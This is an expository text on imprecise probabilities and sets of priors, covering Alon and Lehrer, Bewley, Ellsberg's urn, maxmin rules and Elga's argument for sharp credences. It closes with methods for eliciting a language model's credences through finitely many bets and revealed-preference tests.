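Suppose a commuter judges rain tomorrow at least as likely as a spinner stopping in an arc that covers 30% of the dial, and no more likely than it stopping in an arc that covers 50%. If she has a single probability for rain, it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. This range is the observer's identified set, which contains all the probabilities consistent with the choices observed so far. The triangle of measures that fit the horse-race ranking was also an identified set. The observer can narrow the range for rain by asking about an arc of 40%, then one of 35% or 45% depending on her answer,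 and so on.

But the commuter may reply that she can't say whether rain is more or less likely than the 40% arc, and say the same about 35% and 45%. A set of probabilities, called a set of priors, then represents her beliefs better than a single probability does. More questions would locate the ends of her range more exactly, but they wouldn't narrow it to a single probability. A weather forecast might do that by changing her beliefs.

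### Comparisons that every prior supports

Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, characterise rankings in which an agent judges A at least as likely as B exactly when every probability in some set gives A at least as high a value as B. If some probabilities in the set put A above B and others put B above A, the agent leaves the two events uncompared.

On a finite space, such a set exists if and only if the ranking meets four conditions. Every event is at least as likely as itself, every event is at least as likely as ∅, and ∅ is not at least as likely as S. The fourth condition is generalised finite cancellation. Ordinary finite cancellation forbids contradictory lists of comparisons, but an agent could avoid contradiction just by leaving some events uncompared. The generalised condition therefore also requires her to accept comparisons that follow from those she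 has already made. If Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for every pair on two lists except the last, and the lists balance when the last pair is counted k times, then Bₙ ≿ Aₙ.

For example, with states numbered 1 to 4, suppose the agent judges {1,3} ≿ {2,4} and {1,4} ≿ {2,3}. When we add the two comparisons, states 3 and 4 cancel, leaving two copies of state 1 against two copies of state 2. Every prior that respects both judgements must therefore give state 1 at least as much probability as state 2, so the agent must judge {1} ≿ {2}. Reaching this conclusion by cancellation requires counting the pair {1}, {2} twice.

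The proof resembles Scott's. We represent each comparison as a difference row and consider every row that can be made by multiplying these rows by non-negative numbers and adding the results. If the row for A minus B is among them, generalised cancellation requires A ≿ B. So if the agent does not judge A ≿ B, that row is not among them, and a hyperplane separates it from the collection. The hyperplane provides a probability that respects all of the agent's judgements but makes B more probable than A. The set of priors consists of all probabilities that respect the judgements, so it contains at least one such prior for every missing comparison.

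Infinite spaces need a further condition. If the agent does not judge A ≿ B, it must be possible to cut the complement of A into finitely many non-negligible pieces such that she does not judge A ∪ C ≿ B for any piece C. For a complete ranking, this is Savage's small-event condition. It ensures that the same events are null under every prior, and that S can be cut into pieces to which every prior assigns a small probability.

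In an example adapted from Alon and Lehrer, a parcel is due between noon and one o'clock. The agent is unsure how to divide the probability of its arrival between the two half-hours, but she gives each at least 1/4 and spreads each half-hour's probability evenly within it. Her set of priors contains the two extreme priors below and all their weighted averages.

| Arrival time | Prior favouring the second half-hour | Prior favouring the first half-hour |
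|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Last 12 minutes | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First 27 or last 3 minutes | 0.30 | 0.70 |

She can't compare the first 30 minutes with the last 12, although the first period is two and a half times as long. But she judges "the first 27 or last 3 minutes" at least as likely as "the last 12 minutes", because every prior makes it at least as probable.

In a space this rich, any two different priors disagree about the order of some pair of events. If they agreed about every pair, they would produce the same complete ranking, which would satisfy Savage's condition, and only one measure can almost agree with such a ranking. In a finite space, many priors can produce the same complete ranking, as in the horse race, but that is no reason to think the agent is undecided between them.

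### How much of the set the comparisons reveal

The same comparisons can fit several sets of priors. Alon and Lehrer give an example with an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses and events that each concern only finitely many of them. In the first set of priors, finitely many of the coins may have a 1/3 chance of heads and all the others are fair. In the second, finitely many may be fair and all the others have a 1/3 chance of heads. Both sets also include weighted averages of these priors. The two sets have no prior in common, but they allow the same patterns of chances for any finite group of coins, so they produce exactly the same comparisons.

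Alon and Lehrer suggest taking the largest set that fits, which contains every almost agreeing measure. This set is unique by definition and gives each event its widest range of probabilities. One agent's comparisons include all of another's exactly when the first agent's largest set lies inside the second's.

The observer needs a scale of events with agreed probabilities to determine more than the largest set. The spinner provided one for the commuter because everyone agreed about its odds, but an agent's priors may assign different probabilities to every event that is neither null nor certain. In another of Alon and Lehrer's examples, the set of priors includes one for each event covering half the interval from 0 to 1. That prior spreads a probability of 1/4 evenly over the event and 3/4 evenly over the rest of the interval. An event of length 0.3 can then have any probability from 0.15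 to 0.45, and no event can serve as a standard.

Nehring (2009), in *Imprecise probabilistic beliefs as a context for decision-making under ambiguity*, provides the scale by assuming equidivisibility, which means that any event can be split into two parts that the agent judges equally likely. Repeated halving gives events on whose probability all the priors agree. The comparisons then determine a unique convex and closed set of priors, where "closed" means that the set contains its limits. Alon and Lehrer object that equidivisibility is a strong assumption, since it forces the priors to agree about a rich family of events, and that it can't hold in a finite space. Both points are right, but a fair coin largely meets the first. If every prior treats the coin as fair and independent of the weather, then every prior makes "rain and heads" half as probable as "rain".

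Even with a scale, the range of probabilities for each event is not enough to recover the set of priors. Suppose the probability of rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 and that of a late train from 0.2 to 0.4. If every prior makes rain exactly 0.1 more probable than a late train, the agent judges rain more likely. If the two probabilities vary separately, she can't say which event is more likely.

### Incomplete preferences and actual choices

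Truman Bewley developed a similar theory for preferences. As Alon and Lehrer explain, he kept the axioms of Anscombe and Aumann, which apply to acts that can have lottery tickets as prizes, but dropped the requirement that the agent compare every two acts. His agent likes act f at least as much as act g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in a set. The set is closed, convex and unique, even in a finite space.

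As in Elliott's example, preferences reveal more than comparisons of events because the stakes can vary. If the agent accepts a bet that gains two units of utility on heads and loses three on tails, every prior must give heads a probability of at least 0.6.

The preferences still can't distinguish a set of priors from its convex hull. If f has higher expected utility than g under two priors, it also does under every average of them. An agent who thinks that an urn contains either no black balls or 60 therefore has the same preferences as one who thinks it may contain any number from 0 to 60. The preferences can also fail to reveal a judgement of independence, because averaging priors may not preserve it. Suppose rain and a late train are independent under both of an agent's priors, and each event has probability 0.2 under one prior and 0.8 under the other. Under the equal average of the two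 priors, each event has probability 0.5, but the probability that both occur is 0.34 instead of the 0.25 that independence requires.

An agent may also fail to compare two acts because she can't rank their outcomes. Galaabaatar and Karni (2011) allowed for this by using a set of utility functions alongside the set of priors. Savage's bets avoid the problem because they all use the same two prizes.

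A harder problem is that an agent who can't compare two bets may still have to pick one, and the observer sees only her choice. Adding a penny to one bet can help to distinguish this from a tie. If the bets were equally good, the penny would make that one better, but an agent who can't compare them may still choose either. Which one she chooses depends on her decision rule. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules, three of which give different answers in a simple case. Suppose the probability of H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and an agent who cares only about expected winnings must choose between £100 if H is true, £100 if H is false, and £40 for certain.

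- Maximality permits any option that no other option beats under every prior. All three options pass.
- E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one prior. This excludes the £40, because under every prior one of the bets is worth at least £50.
- Gamma-maximin requires the option with the highest worst-case value. Each bet could be worth as little as £30, so she must take the £40.

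### Ellsberg's urn

Some agents can compare every pair of bets, yet no single probability fits their choices. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent draws one ball and wins £100 if its colour is one they bet on. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow.

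If one probability explained these choices, red would be more probable than black. Red-or-yellow would then be more probable than black-or-yellow, since both include yellow. The choices therefore violate the additivity axiom for likelihood and the sure-thing principle. They also violate Machina and Schmeidler's stronger version of P4.

Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey theories of beliefs that a single prior can't represent. The best known is the maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The agent evaluates each act by its lowest expected utility under any prior in a set, then chooses the act for which this is highest. In the urn, every prior gives red 1/3, while the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3 and yellow gets the rest. Giving £100 a utility of 100 and nothing a utility of 0, the bets have these values:

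| Bet | Probability of winning | Worst-case expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 66.7 |

The maxmin rule therefore ranks red above black and black-or-yellow above red-or-yellow, as most people do. Bewley's rule would leave both pairs unranked, because some priors rank each pair one way and some the other. The maxmin rule adds an attitude to ambiguity, which is a preference for known odds.

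Any range that extends below and above 1/3, such as 0.32 to 0.34, would produce the two choices, so they don't show that the range is 0 to 2/3. The observer therefore has an identified set whose members are themselves sets of priors. Further questions can shrink the identified set until only one set of priors remains, but that set may still contain many priors.

The maxmin agent also likes to hedge. She is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, each worth 0 in the worst case. If a fair coin decides, after the draw, which of the two bets she has, she wins with probability 1/3 however many balls are black, so this mixture is worth 33.3. Expected utility theory requires independence, the condition that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes the preference between them. Her preferences violate it, because mixing each bet with the yellow bet raises the value of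 the black bet to 33.3 but leaves the yellow bet at 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler require only certainty independence, which covers mixtures with an act that gives the same outcome in every state. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, use the same axiom to characterise statisticians who judge an estimator by its worst performance over a closed, convex set of distributions.

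Alon and Lehrer show how completing an incomplete ranking of events can produce a maxmin ranking. Suppose the agent has a rich family of events with agreed probabilities, such as arcs of the spinner. Wherever her original comparisons don't make an event E at least as likely as one of these, she now ranks the event with the agreed probability strictly above E. She otherwise keeps her original comparisons. If her new ranking is complete and transitive, and satisfies the small-event condition for the events with agreed probabilities, it must order all events by their lowest probability. Ordering them by their highest probability instead would describe someone who seeks ambiguity.

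### Separating beliefs from attitudes to ambiguity

If the observer knows that an agent follows the maxmin rule, the agent's preferences determine a unique closed, convex set of priors. But a cautious choice may come from a wide range of priors or from a strong dislike of uncertainty about a narrow range, and the observer has to decide how much of the caution to attribute to each.

A common generalisation, alpha-maxmin, evaluates an act by a weighted average of its worst and best expected utilities, with weight α on the worst. Three agents face Ellsberg's urn:

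| Range for black | α | Value of a bet on black | Value of a bet on red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.233 to 0.433 | 1 | 23.3 | 56.7 |
| 0.133 to 0.533 | 0.75 | 23.3 | 56.7 |
| 0 to 0.667 | 0.65 | 23.3 | 56.7 |

All three agents have the same preferences between acts that depend on the colour of the ball. If a range extends a distance d on either side of 1/3, the less favourable of black and yellow gets a weight of 1/3 + (2α − 1)d. Only the product (2α − 1)d affects choices, and it is 0.1 for each of these agents. If α is 1/2, the product is 0 for any such range, so even an agent with very imprecise beliefs chooses as if black had probability 1/3.

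In 2004, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed a way to separate an agent's beliefs from her attitude to ambiguity. They call a preference for f over g unambiguous if it still holds when both acts are mixed with any third act, in any proportion. These preferences have the same form as Bewley's, so they determine a set of priors, and the rest of the ranking is attributed to the agent's attitude. But the three agents have the same preferences, so this method assigns them all the same range, 0.233 to 0.433, and can't recover the wider beliefs of the other two. As with state-dependent utility, the observer gets a unique answer by adopting a convention for dividing the agent's preferences into parts.

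Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found considerable variation between people. They reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget between three securities, each paying out in a different one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. A subject shows Ellsberg's pattern by buying more of the security with known odds than of the cheaper uncertain one, and still doing so when the prices of the two uncertain securities are swapped. Under a single prior, the first choice requires one uncertain state to have a probability below 1/3 and the second requires the same of the other, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 2/3.

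Dembo and colleagues scored how closely each subject's choices fit each theory. A score of 0.9 means that inconsistencies cost the subject up to 10% of the budget. Only 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities, compared with 68.2% for a looser condition that allows multiple priors. A model they interpret as alpha-maxmin fitted 42.9% of subjects better than probabilistic sophistication did, and 44.8% worse. The best-fitting α was typically just above 1/2, so ambiguity aversion was mild on average. This suggests a set of priors is a useful description of many people but a poor default for everyone. The choices were also noisy, and only 20 subjects were perfectly consistent with maximising any well-behaved utility function.

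Models that put a probability on the priors themselves and smoothly penalise variation between them face a similar problem. Dembo and colleagues note that, in one common version, the ambiguity aversion parameter and the scale of utility enter only as a product, so choices can't identify them separately.

### When the set shrinks to one probability

What it takes to reach a single probability depends on which kind of set the observer has.

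| Description of the agent | What leaves a single probability |
|---|---|
| One prior, known only from a finite ranking | Enough independent ties |
| One prior, known from a ranking of a rich space | Fineness and tightness |
| Multi-prior comparisons of events | The agent compares every pair of events, and Alon and Lehrer's small-event condition holds |
| Bewley preferences | The agent compares every pair of acts |
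| Maxmin preferences | Mixing two acts with any third act never changes which is better |

In the first two rows, the agent already has a single probability, and the conditions allow the observer to find it. In the other rows, the conditions restrict the agent's own beliefs or preferences. A maxmin agent has a single probability if the lowest probabilities of each event and its complement add up to 1, since the highest probability of the event then equals its lowest. All of these results also assume that the utility of an outcome doesn't vary with the state.

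### Whether rational credences can be imprecise

Some philosophers think that the evidence can make a precise credence unreasonable. George Boole wrote in 1854 that it would be "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation, as an emotion of the mind, can be measured by any numerical standard (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*). *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) opposes the modern version of this view but illustrates it well. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There seems to be no good reason to say that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 54% instead of 18% or 91%. James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, more computing power or better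 introspection wouldn't help, because the evidence itself doesn't support a precise number.

Elga's objection concerns two bets on a proposition H, offered one straight after the other to an agent who cares only about money:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5. An agent with a single probability p for H always accepts at least one, because A has a positive expected value if p is below 0.6 and B has one if p is above 0.4. But if her probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Many rules for imprecise credences then let her refuse both bets. Elga thinks this is irrational, since she knows in advance that both bets are coming and that accepting both would leave her better off than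 refusing both, whether or not H is true.

A defender could adopt a stricter rule, such as evaluating each bet at the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. Elga replies that if the evidence doesn't support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is odd for that evidence to make a $100 ticket on H worth exactly $45. Elga (2012) adds, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that the rule is even worse than he had thought, because Sarah Moss showed that it can produce betting behaviour that no single probability matches. For example, if an agent has no opinion about which of three horses will win, each horse's probability ranges from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 1/2, so the midpoints add up to 1.5.

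Another proposal is that refusing A changes what the agent may do next. Refusing A might narrow her range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that she accepts B. But then choosing to wear a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Alternatively, she might keep her beliefs and form a plan to accept B, or regard refusing both bets as irrational even though each refusal is rational on its own. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered A earlier, so he thinks it can't be rationally required in one case and optional in the other. Some decision theorists reject this step because they think a rational agent should sometimes carry out a plan even if, considered afresh, nothing she cares about favours doing so.

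Isaac Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both bets, and denied that she must use the same prior for each choice. His answer seems unsatisfying, because an agent who foresees both choices and still forgoes a certain $5 serves none of her own aims. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

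The maxmin rule offers a better answer. Elga conceded this in 2012, after Teddy Seidenfeld pressed him on it and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich independently explained it. The agent can foresee that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B's worst expected value is negative, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will then accept B, because this replaces a worst expected value of −$5 with a certain gain of $5. So if she looks ahead, the rule requires her to accept A.

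But the rule can require an agent who looks ahead to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a fair coin is independent of a proposition X, whose probability for her ranges from 0 to 1. She can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, which is worth $2.50 under every prior. Before she decides, someone offers to tell her whether the coin and X "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and X is true, or it landed tails and X is false. If they match, heads is as likely as X, and if they don't, heads is as likely as not-X. After either answer, her probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth −$10 in the worst case and she refuses it. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to be told.

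Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, blames such difficulties partly on the demand for consistent choices. He argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity looks for robust options, and that which options are robust legitimately depends on what else is available. If one insists on consistency anyway, he argues, aversion to ambiguity is only a "semi-rational" response. The defence of imprecision also faces a difficulty unrelated to bets. Joyce thinks that credences are rational or irrational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that he can't combine this with his view of imprecise credences. They rely on a theorem that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, which is a measure of accuracy by which every credal state, judged by its own probabilities, has a better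 expected score than any other.

Elga's thesis requires a perfectly rational agent to have some precise credence about the toothpaste, but it allows two such agents with the same evidence to have different ones. It applies only to perfectly rational agents, and Elga acknowledges that theories such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's may correctly describe agents who fall short of perfect rationality. An observer who wants to know what an actual agent believes therefore can't infer from his argument that the agent has a single probability, and has to test for one.

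## Eliciting an AI system's credences with a finite number of bets

Savage's conditions concern infinitely many comparisons, but a researcher who offers bets to a language model observes only finitely many choices. If the researcher selects the bets well, these choices can narrow the model's credence to a small range or show that no single credence fits them.

### Finding a switching point by halving

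Let E be the event that it rains in Boston tomorrow. The researcher offers the model two tickets with the same prize. One wins if E occurs, and the other wins with probability t, using a chance device whose probabilities are agreed. The model should choose the ticket on E when t is near 0 and the ticket on the device when t is near 1. The value of t at which its choice changes is its switching point. If the model has a single credence in E and the prize is worth the same whether or not it rains, the switching point equals that credence.

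*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt of much the same form. It offers a choice between a p% probability of winning $100 and a chance of winning $100 described by a verbal marker of uncertainty. To measure a credence, one would replace the verbal marker with an event.

The quickest way to find the switching point is to halve the remaining interval with each question. Suppose the switching point is 0.37. The model chooses the device at t = 0.5, the ticket on E at 0.25 and the device at 0.375. It then chooses the ticket at 0.3125, 0.34375, 0.359375 and 0.3671875. These seven answers show that the switching point lies between 0.3671875 and 0.375, an interval of width 1/128. Three more questions would reduce the width to less than 0.001.

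Seven tosses of a fair coin are enough for the device, because they have 128 equally likely sequences. The ticket for t = 0.375 wins on 48 of them. Without the tosses, if the only events were rain and no rain, the model's ranking would show only whether its credence in rain was above or below 1/2. The tosses divide each of these events into 128 smaller ones, which allows finer comparisons, and further tosses would divide them again. To use the coin this way, the researcher has to assume that the model accepts the stated odds and treats the coin as independent of the weather. The researcher can test whether it accepts the odds by offering it choices between tickets on the coin alone.

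Using only two outcomes, the prize and nothing, also keeps the model's attitude to money out of the calculation. When the outcomes vary, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead to the same choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found that simulated choices of this kind barely distinguished beliefs from utilities. Replacing some of them with choices involving lotteries at stated odds made the utilities identifiable in principle, but narrowed the utility estimates by less than 1% when the total number of choices stayed the same.

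A weakness of halving is that the answers can never contradict each other. Every sequence of seven answers picks out some interval, so even a model that chose at random would appear to have a credence precise to within 1/128.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a slower method that can expose inconsistency. They ask a model whether to label a case positive, given costs for a false positive and a false negative that add up to 10. If these costs are 3 and 7 respectively, a positive label has the lower expected cost when the probability that the case is positive is above 0.3. Varying the costs gives nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and Sun and colleagues infer a belief only if the model's decisions change at most once, from positive to negative, as the threshold rises. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine answers,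 10 meet this condition, so a model that answered at random would pass about 2% of the time. A researcher could combine the methods by asking about nine evenly spaced values of t, then halving the interval where the answer changes four times, which would narrow it to a width of 0.00625 in 13 questions.

### The complement test

The researcher next repeats the procedure for not-E, the event that it stays dry. If the model has a single additive probability, the two switching points add up to 1. With seven questions for each event, the researcher knows the sum to within 1/64.

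Suppose the switching points are 0.30 for rain and 0.50 for dry weather. No single probability fits both, because a model with a credence of 0.30 in rain would switch at 0.70 for dry weather. A maxmin agent values each ticket by its lowest chance of winning. The device is worth t under every prior, so the agent's switching point for an event equals its lowest probability for that event. Both switching points therefore fit a maxmin agent whose probabilities for rain range from 0.30 to 0.50, since its lowest probability for dry weather is 0.50.

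But the range from 0.30 to 0.50 depends on assuming that the agent follows the maxmin rule. An alpha-maxmin agent that puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case would have the same switching points if its probabilities for rain ranged from 0.20 to 0.60. An agent with a single credence of 0.40 would also have them if it valued every ticket without stated odds as if its chance of winning were 0.10 lower.

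The last possibility is a concern with language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents the same decision problem in three ways: with a target probability for acting, with penalties for each type of error, and as a bet with specified payoffs. Models often required a higher probability to act when the prompt described acting as placing a bet, although this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. If a prompt calls the weather ticket a bet and the other ticket a lottery, a model's reluctance to bet could lower both switching points.

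A control can help to distinguish the effect of the wording from the effect of uncertainty about the weather. The researcher describes a second device, with a stated 40% chance of winning, in the same words as the weather ticket. If the model switches at 0.30 for this device and at 0.50 for its complement, the sum's shortfall from 1 can't come from uncertainty about the odds. If it switches at 0.40 and 0.60, an imprecise or cautious attitude to the weather becomes more plausible.

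The complement test does not detect state-dependent utility. Suppose the prize is computing time on a server, and E is the event that the server develops a fault tonight. The model acts on a credence of 0.4 in a fault, and the prize has utility 1 if there is no fault but only 0.5 if there is one. The ticket on a fault is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the ticket on no fault is worth 0.6. Having the prize for certain is worth 0.8, so a device ticket that wins with probability t is worth 0.8t. The switching points are therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. These add up to 1, so the model passes the test, but the researcher would report a credence of 0.25 in a fault instead of 0.4.

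Under expected utility, the switching points for E and not-E add up to 1 however the prize's utility varies between the two cases. The tickets on E and not-E together guarantee the prize, so their values add up to the value of having it for certain, and each switching point is a ticket's value divided by that total. Because probability and utility can offset each other in this way, *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the attribution of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

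The researcher can still reduce the risk by trying several prizes whose value the event is unlikely to affect. If computing time gives a switching point of 0.25 and a donation to charity gives 0.40, the value of at least one of these prizes depends on the state. If every prize gives the same figure, they may all share the same distortion, but this seems unlikely when the prizes are so different.

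### Why an interval may remain

When the researcher can't narrow a credence to a single number, the likely causes are that the researcher asked too few questions, the model's answers are noisy, or the model has no settled preference between the tickets over a range of t.

Helzner's model of noisy choice shows what noise does to the halving procedure. If p is the model's credence in E, the chance that it chooses the ticket on E is

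1 / (1 + e^(−α(p − t)))

Here α measures how sensitive the choices are to expected utility. If α is 0, the model chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the better ticket more reliably. At t = p, it chooses each ticket with probability 1/2.

Suppose p is 0.37 and α is 20. The model then answers the first question, at t = 0.5, wrongly about 7% of the time, and the second, at t = 0.25, wrongly about 8% of the time. About one run in seven therefore includes a wrong answer in the first two questions. The procedure never returns to the half it has discarded, so after a wrong answer the remaining questions produce a narrow interval that does not contain p.

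Repeating each question helps, but the number of repeats needed rises steeply near the switching point. At t = 0.27, the model chooses E 88% of the time, and a few dozen repeats would clearly distinguish this from 50%. At t = 0.36, it chooses E only 55% of the time, and the difference from 50% reaches two standard errors only after about 400 repeats. Fitting the whole curve to answers at many values of t is more efficient.

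If the researcher can access the model's token probabilities, most of these repeats may be unnecessary. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reads off the probability the model gives each option at the token where it makes its choice. It calls this distribution "model belief", but the term can mislead here. The model's credence in rain is the value of t at which it chooses each ticket with probability one half, so a 55% chance of choosing the ticket on rain at t = 0.36 does not mean a 55% credence in rain.

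If the model can't compare the tickets between t = 0.30 and t = 0.50, there may be no such value. Its choices in that range depend on how it picks when it has no preference. If it picks at random, the frequency stays flat across the range instead of falling steadily. If it always picks the option listed first, repeating the question gives the same answer, so the model appears to have a preference. Reversing the order of the options reveals the order effect, because the model switches at t = 0.50 when the ticket on E is listed first and at t = 0.30 when the device is.

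A model with a single credence may also favour the first option, so this pattern alone doesn't establish incomparability. The researcher should also reverse the options for a device with stated odds. If the gap is just as wide for that device, it comes from a bias towards whichever option is listed first.

| Cause | Repeating the same question | Trying new values of t | Slightly raising t |
|---|---|---|---|
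| Too few questions | Same answer | Each answer halves the interval | Changes the answer only at the switching point |
| Noisy answers | Answers vary, most of all near the switching point | The frequency of choosing E falls steadily and passes 1/2 once | Makes the device a little more popular |
| Stable incomparability | Depends on how the model picks | No settled preference across a range | No effect inside the range |

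Fitting a curve isn't enough for this diagnosis. Helzner points out that his approach excludes theories such as Isaac Levi's, in which two permissible options may be incomparable rather than equally good. A curve fitted to the choices of an agent of the kind Levi describes would still yield a single credence, and its low α would make the incomparability look like noise.

Repeated queries measure only the random variation in the answers to one prompt. They reveal even less at a sampling temperature of zero, because this setting removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the model will usually repeat itself whether or not it has a firm preference.

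Rewording the prompt tests whether the switching point depends on how the event is described. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes writing the formal problem first, then generating several descriptions of it and testing the answers together. An inconsistency between two descriptions counts against the model just like any other inconsistency. If a model switches reliably at 0.30 with one wording and at 0.50 with another, more repeats won't narrow the gap. Treating the gap as the model's set of priors would also be premature, since it may show only how much the wording matters. If the value of the prize depends on the weather, neither repeats nor rewordings will reveal this, because the same distortion affects every answer.

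### A test for a batch of purchases

Andrews also proposes testing whether a language model's choices fit any single prior. He uses a condition from *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito 2015) that applies to a finite number of purchases. The researcher names a few states, such as rain and dry weather, and sells a security for each. A unit of the rain security pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. In each round, the researcher sets the prices and a budget, and the model chooses how many units of each security to buy. The data are the prices and purchases from every round.

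In a supplement, Echenique and Saito give an example with two states and two rounds, shown here with weather for the states:

| Round | Price of rain | Price of dry | Rain units bought | Dry units bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the model maximises expected utility and is risk-averse, so that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. In round 1, it buys more bets on rain than on dry weather, although bets on rain cost one and a half times as much, so its probability for rain must be at least one and a half times its probability for dry weather. In round 2, the prices are equal and it buys more bets on dry weather, so its probability for dry weather must be at least as high as its probability for rain. No prior satisfies both requirements.

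The general condition, which Echenique and Saito call the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, extends this reasoning to any number of states and rounds. Take any list of pairs of purchases, possibly with repeats, that meets three requirements:

1. In each pair, the purchase on the left is larger than the one on the right.
2. Each state appears on the left as often as on the right.
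3. Each round appears on the left as often as on the right.

For each pair, we divide the price on the left by the price on the right. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1. In the example, we can pair the 2 rain units of round 1 with the 1 dry unit of the same round, and the 4 dry units of round 2 with the 3 rain units. The product is 3/2 × 1/1 = 1.5, so the data fail the test.

The second and third requirements resemble the balanced lists in finite cancellation. Balancing the states cancels their unknown probabilities, and balancing the rounds cancels the unknown value of extra money in each round's budget. Echenique and Saito prove that the condition holds if and only if there is a prior that gives every state positive probability, and an increasing, risk-averse utility function, under which every purchase is optimal.

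A researcher doesn't have to check every possible list, because a linear program can settle the question. If the model buys a positive amount of a security, its purchase is optimal when

probability of the state × value of an extra dollar there = price × value of extra budget in that round

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes the equations linear in the unknowns. The program also requires that an extra dollar is never worth more after a larger purchase than after a smaller one. With three states and ten rounds, there are 30 equations and 43 unknowns. If no solution exists, a theorem like the one behind Scott's proof guarantees that some list of pairs violates the condition.

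Since real choices rarely fit perfectly, Andrews also measures how badly the data fail the test. He counts one purchase as larger than another only if it is still larger after he multiplies it by a number e between 0 and 1. The largest e at which the data pass is called E, and the penalty is 1 − E. In the example, every violation uses the comparison between 4 dry units and 3 rain units in round 2. When e falls to 3/4, the 4 units count as 3 and are no longer larger, so the penalty is 0.25. A developer could report the penalty as a test result or use it in training. Andrews found no tests of this kind on language models.

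A graded measure is useful because people fail such tests too. *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, by Echenique, Imai and Saito, reports an experiment in which most subjects' choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. The subjects responded to price changes in the direction that subjective expected utility predicts, but too weakly to be consistent with it.

The state-dependent version of the condition compares only purchases in the same state, and the example passes it. If it rains, an extra dollar could be worth 3 after buying two units and 1 after buying three. If it stays dry, an extra dollar could be worth 2 after buying one unit and 1 after buying four. These values match the prices in both rounds. But passing this weaker test gives no information about the model's probabilities, because every prior that gives each state a positive probability then fits equally well,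 as *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) confirms.

Passing the original test doesn't rule out state-dependent utility either. If a state makes all money more or less valuable, the purchases still pass, but the prior inferred from them is misleading. The test can detect a change in the shape of the utility function only if the prices vary enough. For instance, if every purchase of the rain security is larger than every purchase of the dry security, no balanced list can compare the two states, and the two versions of the test are equivalent. The researcher should therefore make each security expensive enough in some rounds that the model buys less of it than of the other.

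### What passing and failing establish

If a model passes, at least one prior fits its choices, but many others may fit too. Suppose rain and dry both cost 1 in the first round, and the model buys 6 units of rain and 4 of dry. In the second round, rain costs 2 and dry costs 1, and it buys 3 units of rain and 5 of dry. The first purchase fits only if rain is at least as likely as dry weather, and the second only if rain is at most twice as likely. Any probability of rain from 1/2 to 2/3 therefore fits when paired with a suitable utility function. Andrews suggests that, once a model has passed, we examine all the priors and utility functions that fit its choices.

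More rounds can narrow the range, much as the halving procedure does. At a price ratio of 1.5, buying more rain would mean the probability of rain was at least 0.6, and buying more dry would mean it was at most 0.6. But with any finite number of rounds, a range will usually remain.

A model whose purchases fit expected utility with a single prior may still have a set of priors. With two states and two rounds, any purchases that fit a risk-averse maxmin agent also fit expected utility with a single prior. Echenique and Saito show that with four rounds, purchases can fit the maxmin agent without fitting a single prior. A two-state experiment meant to detect ambiguity aversion therefore needs more than two rounds of purchases.

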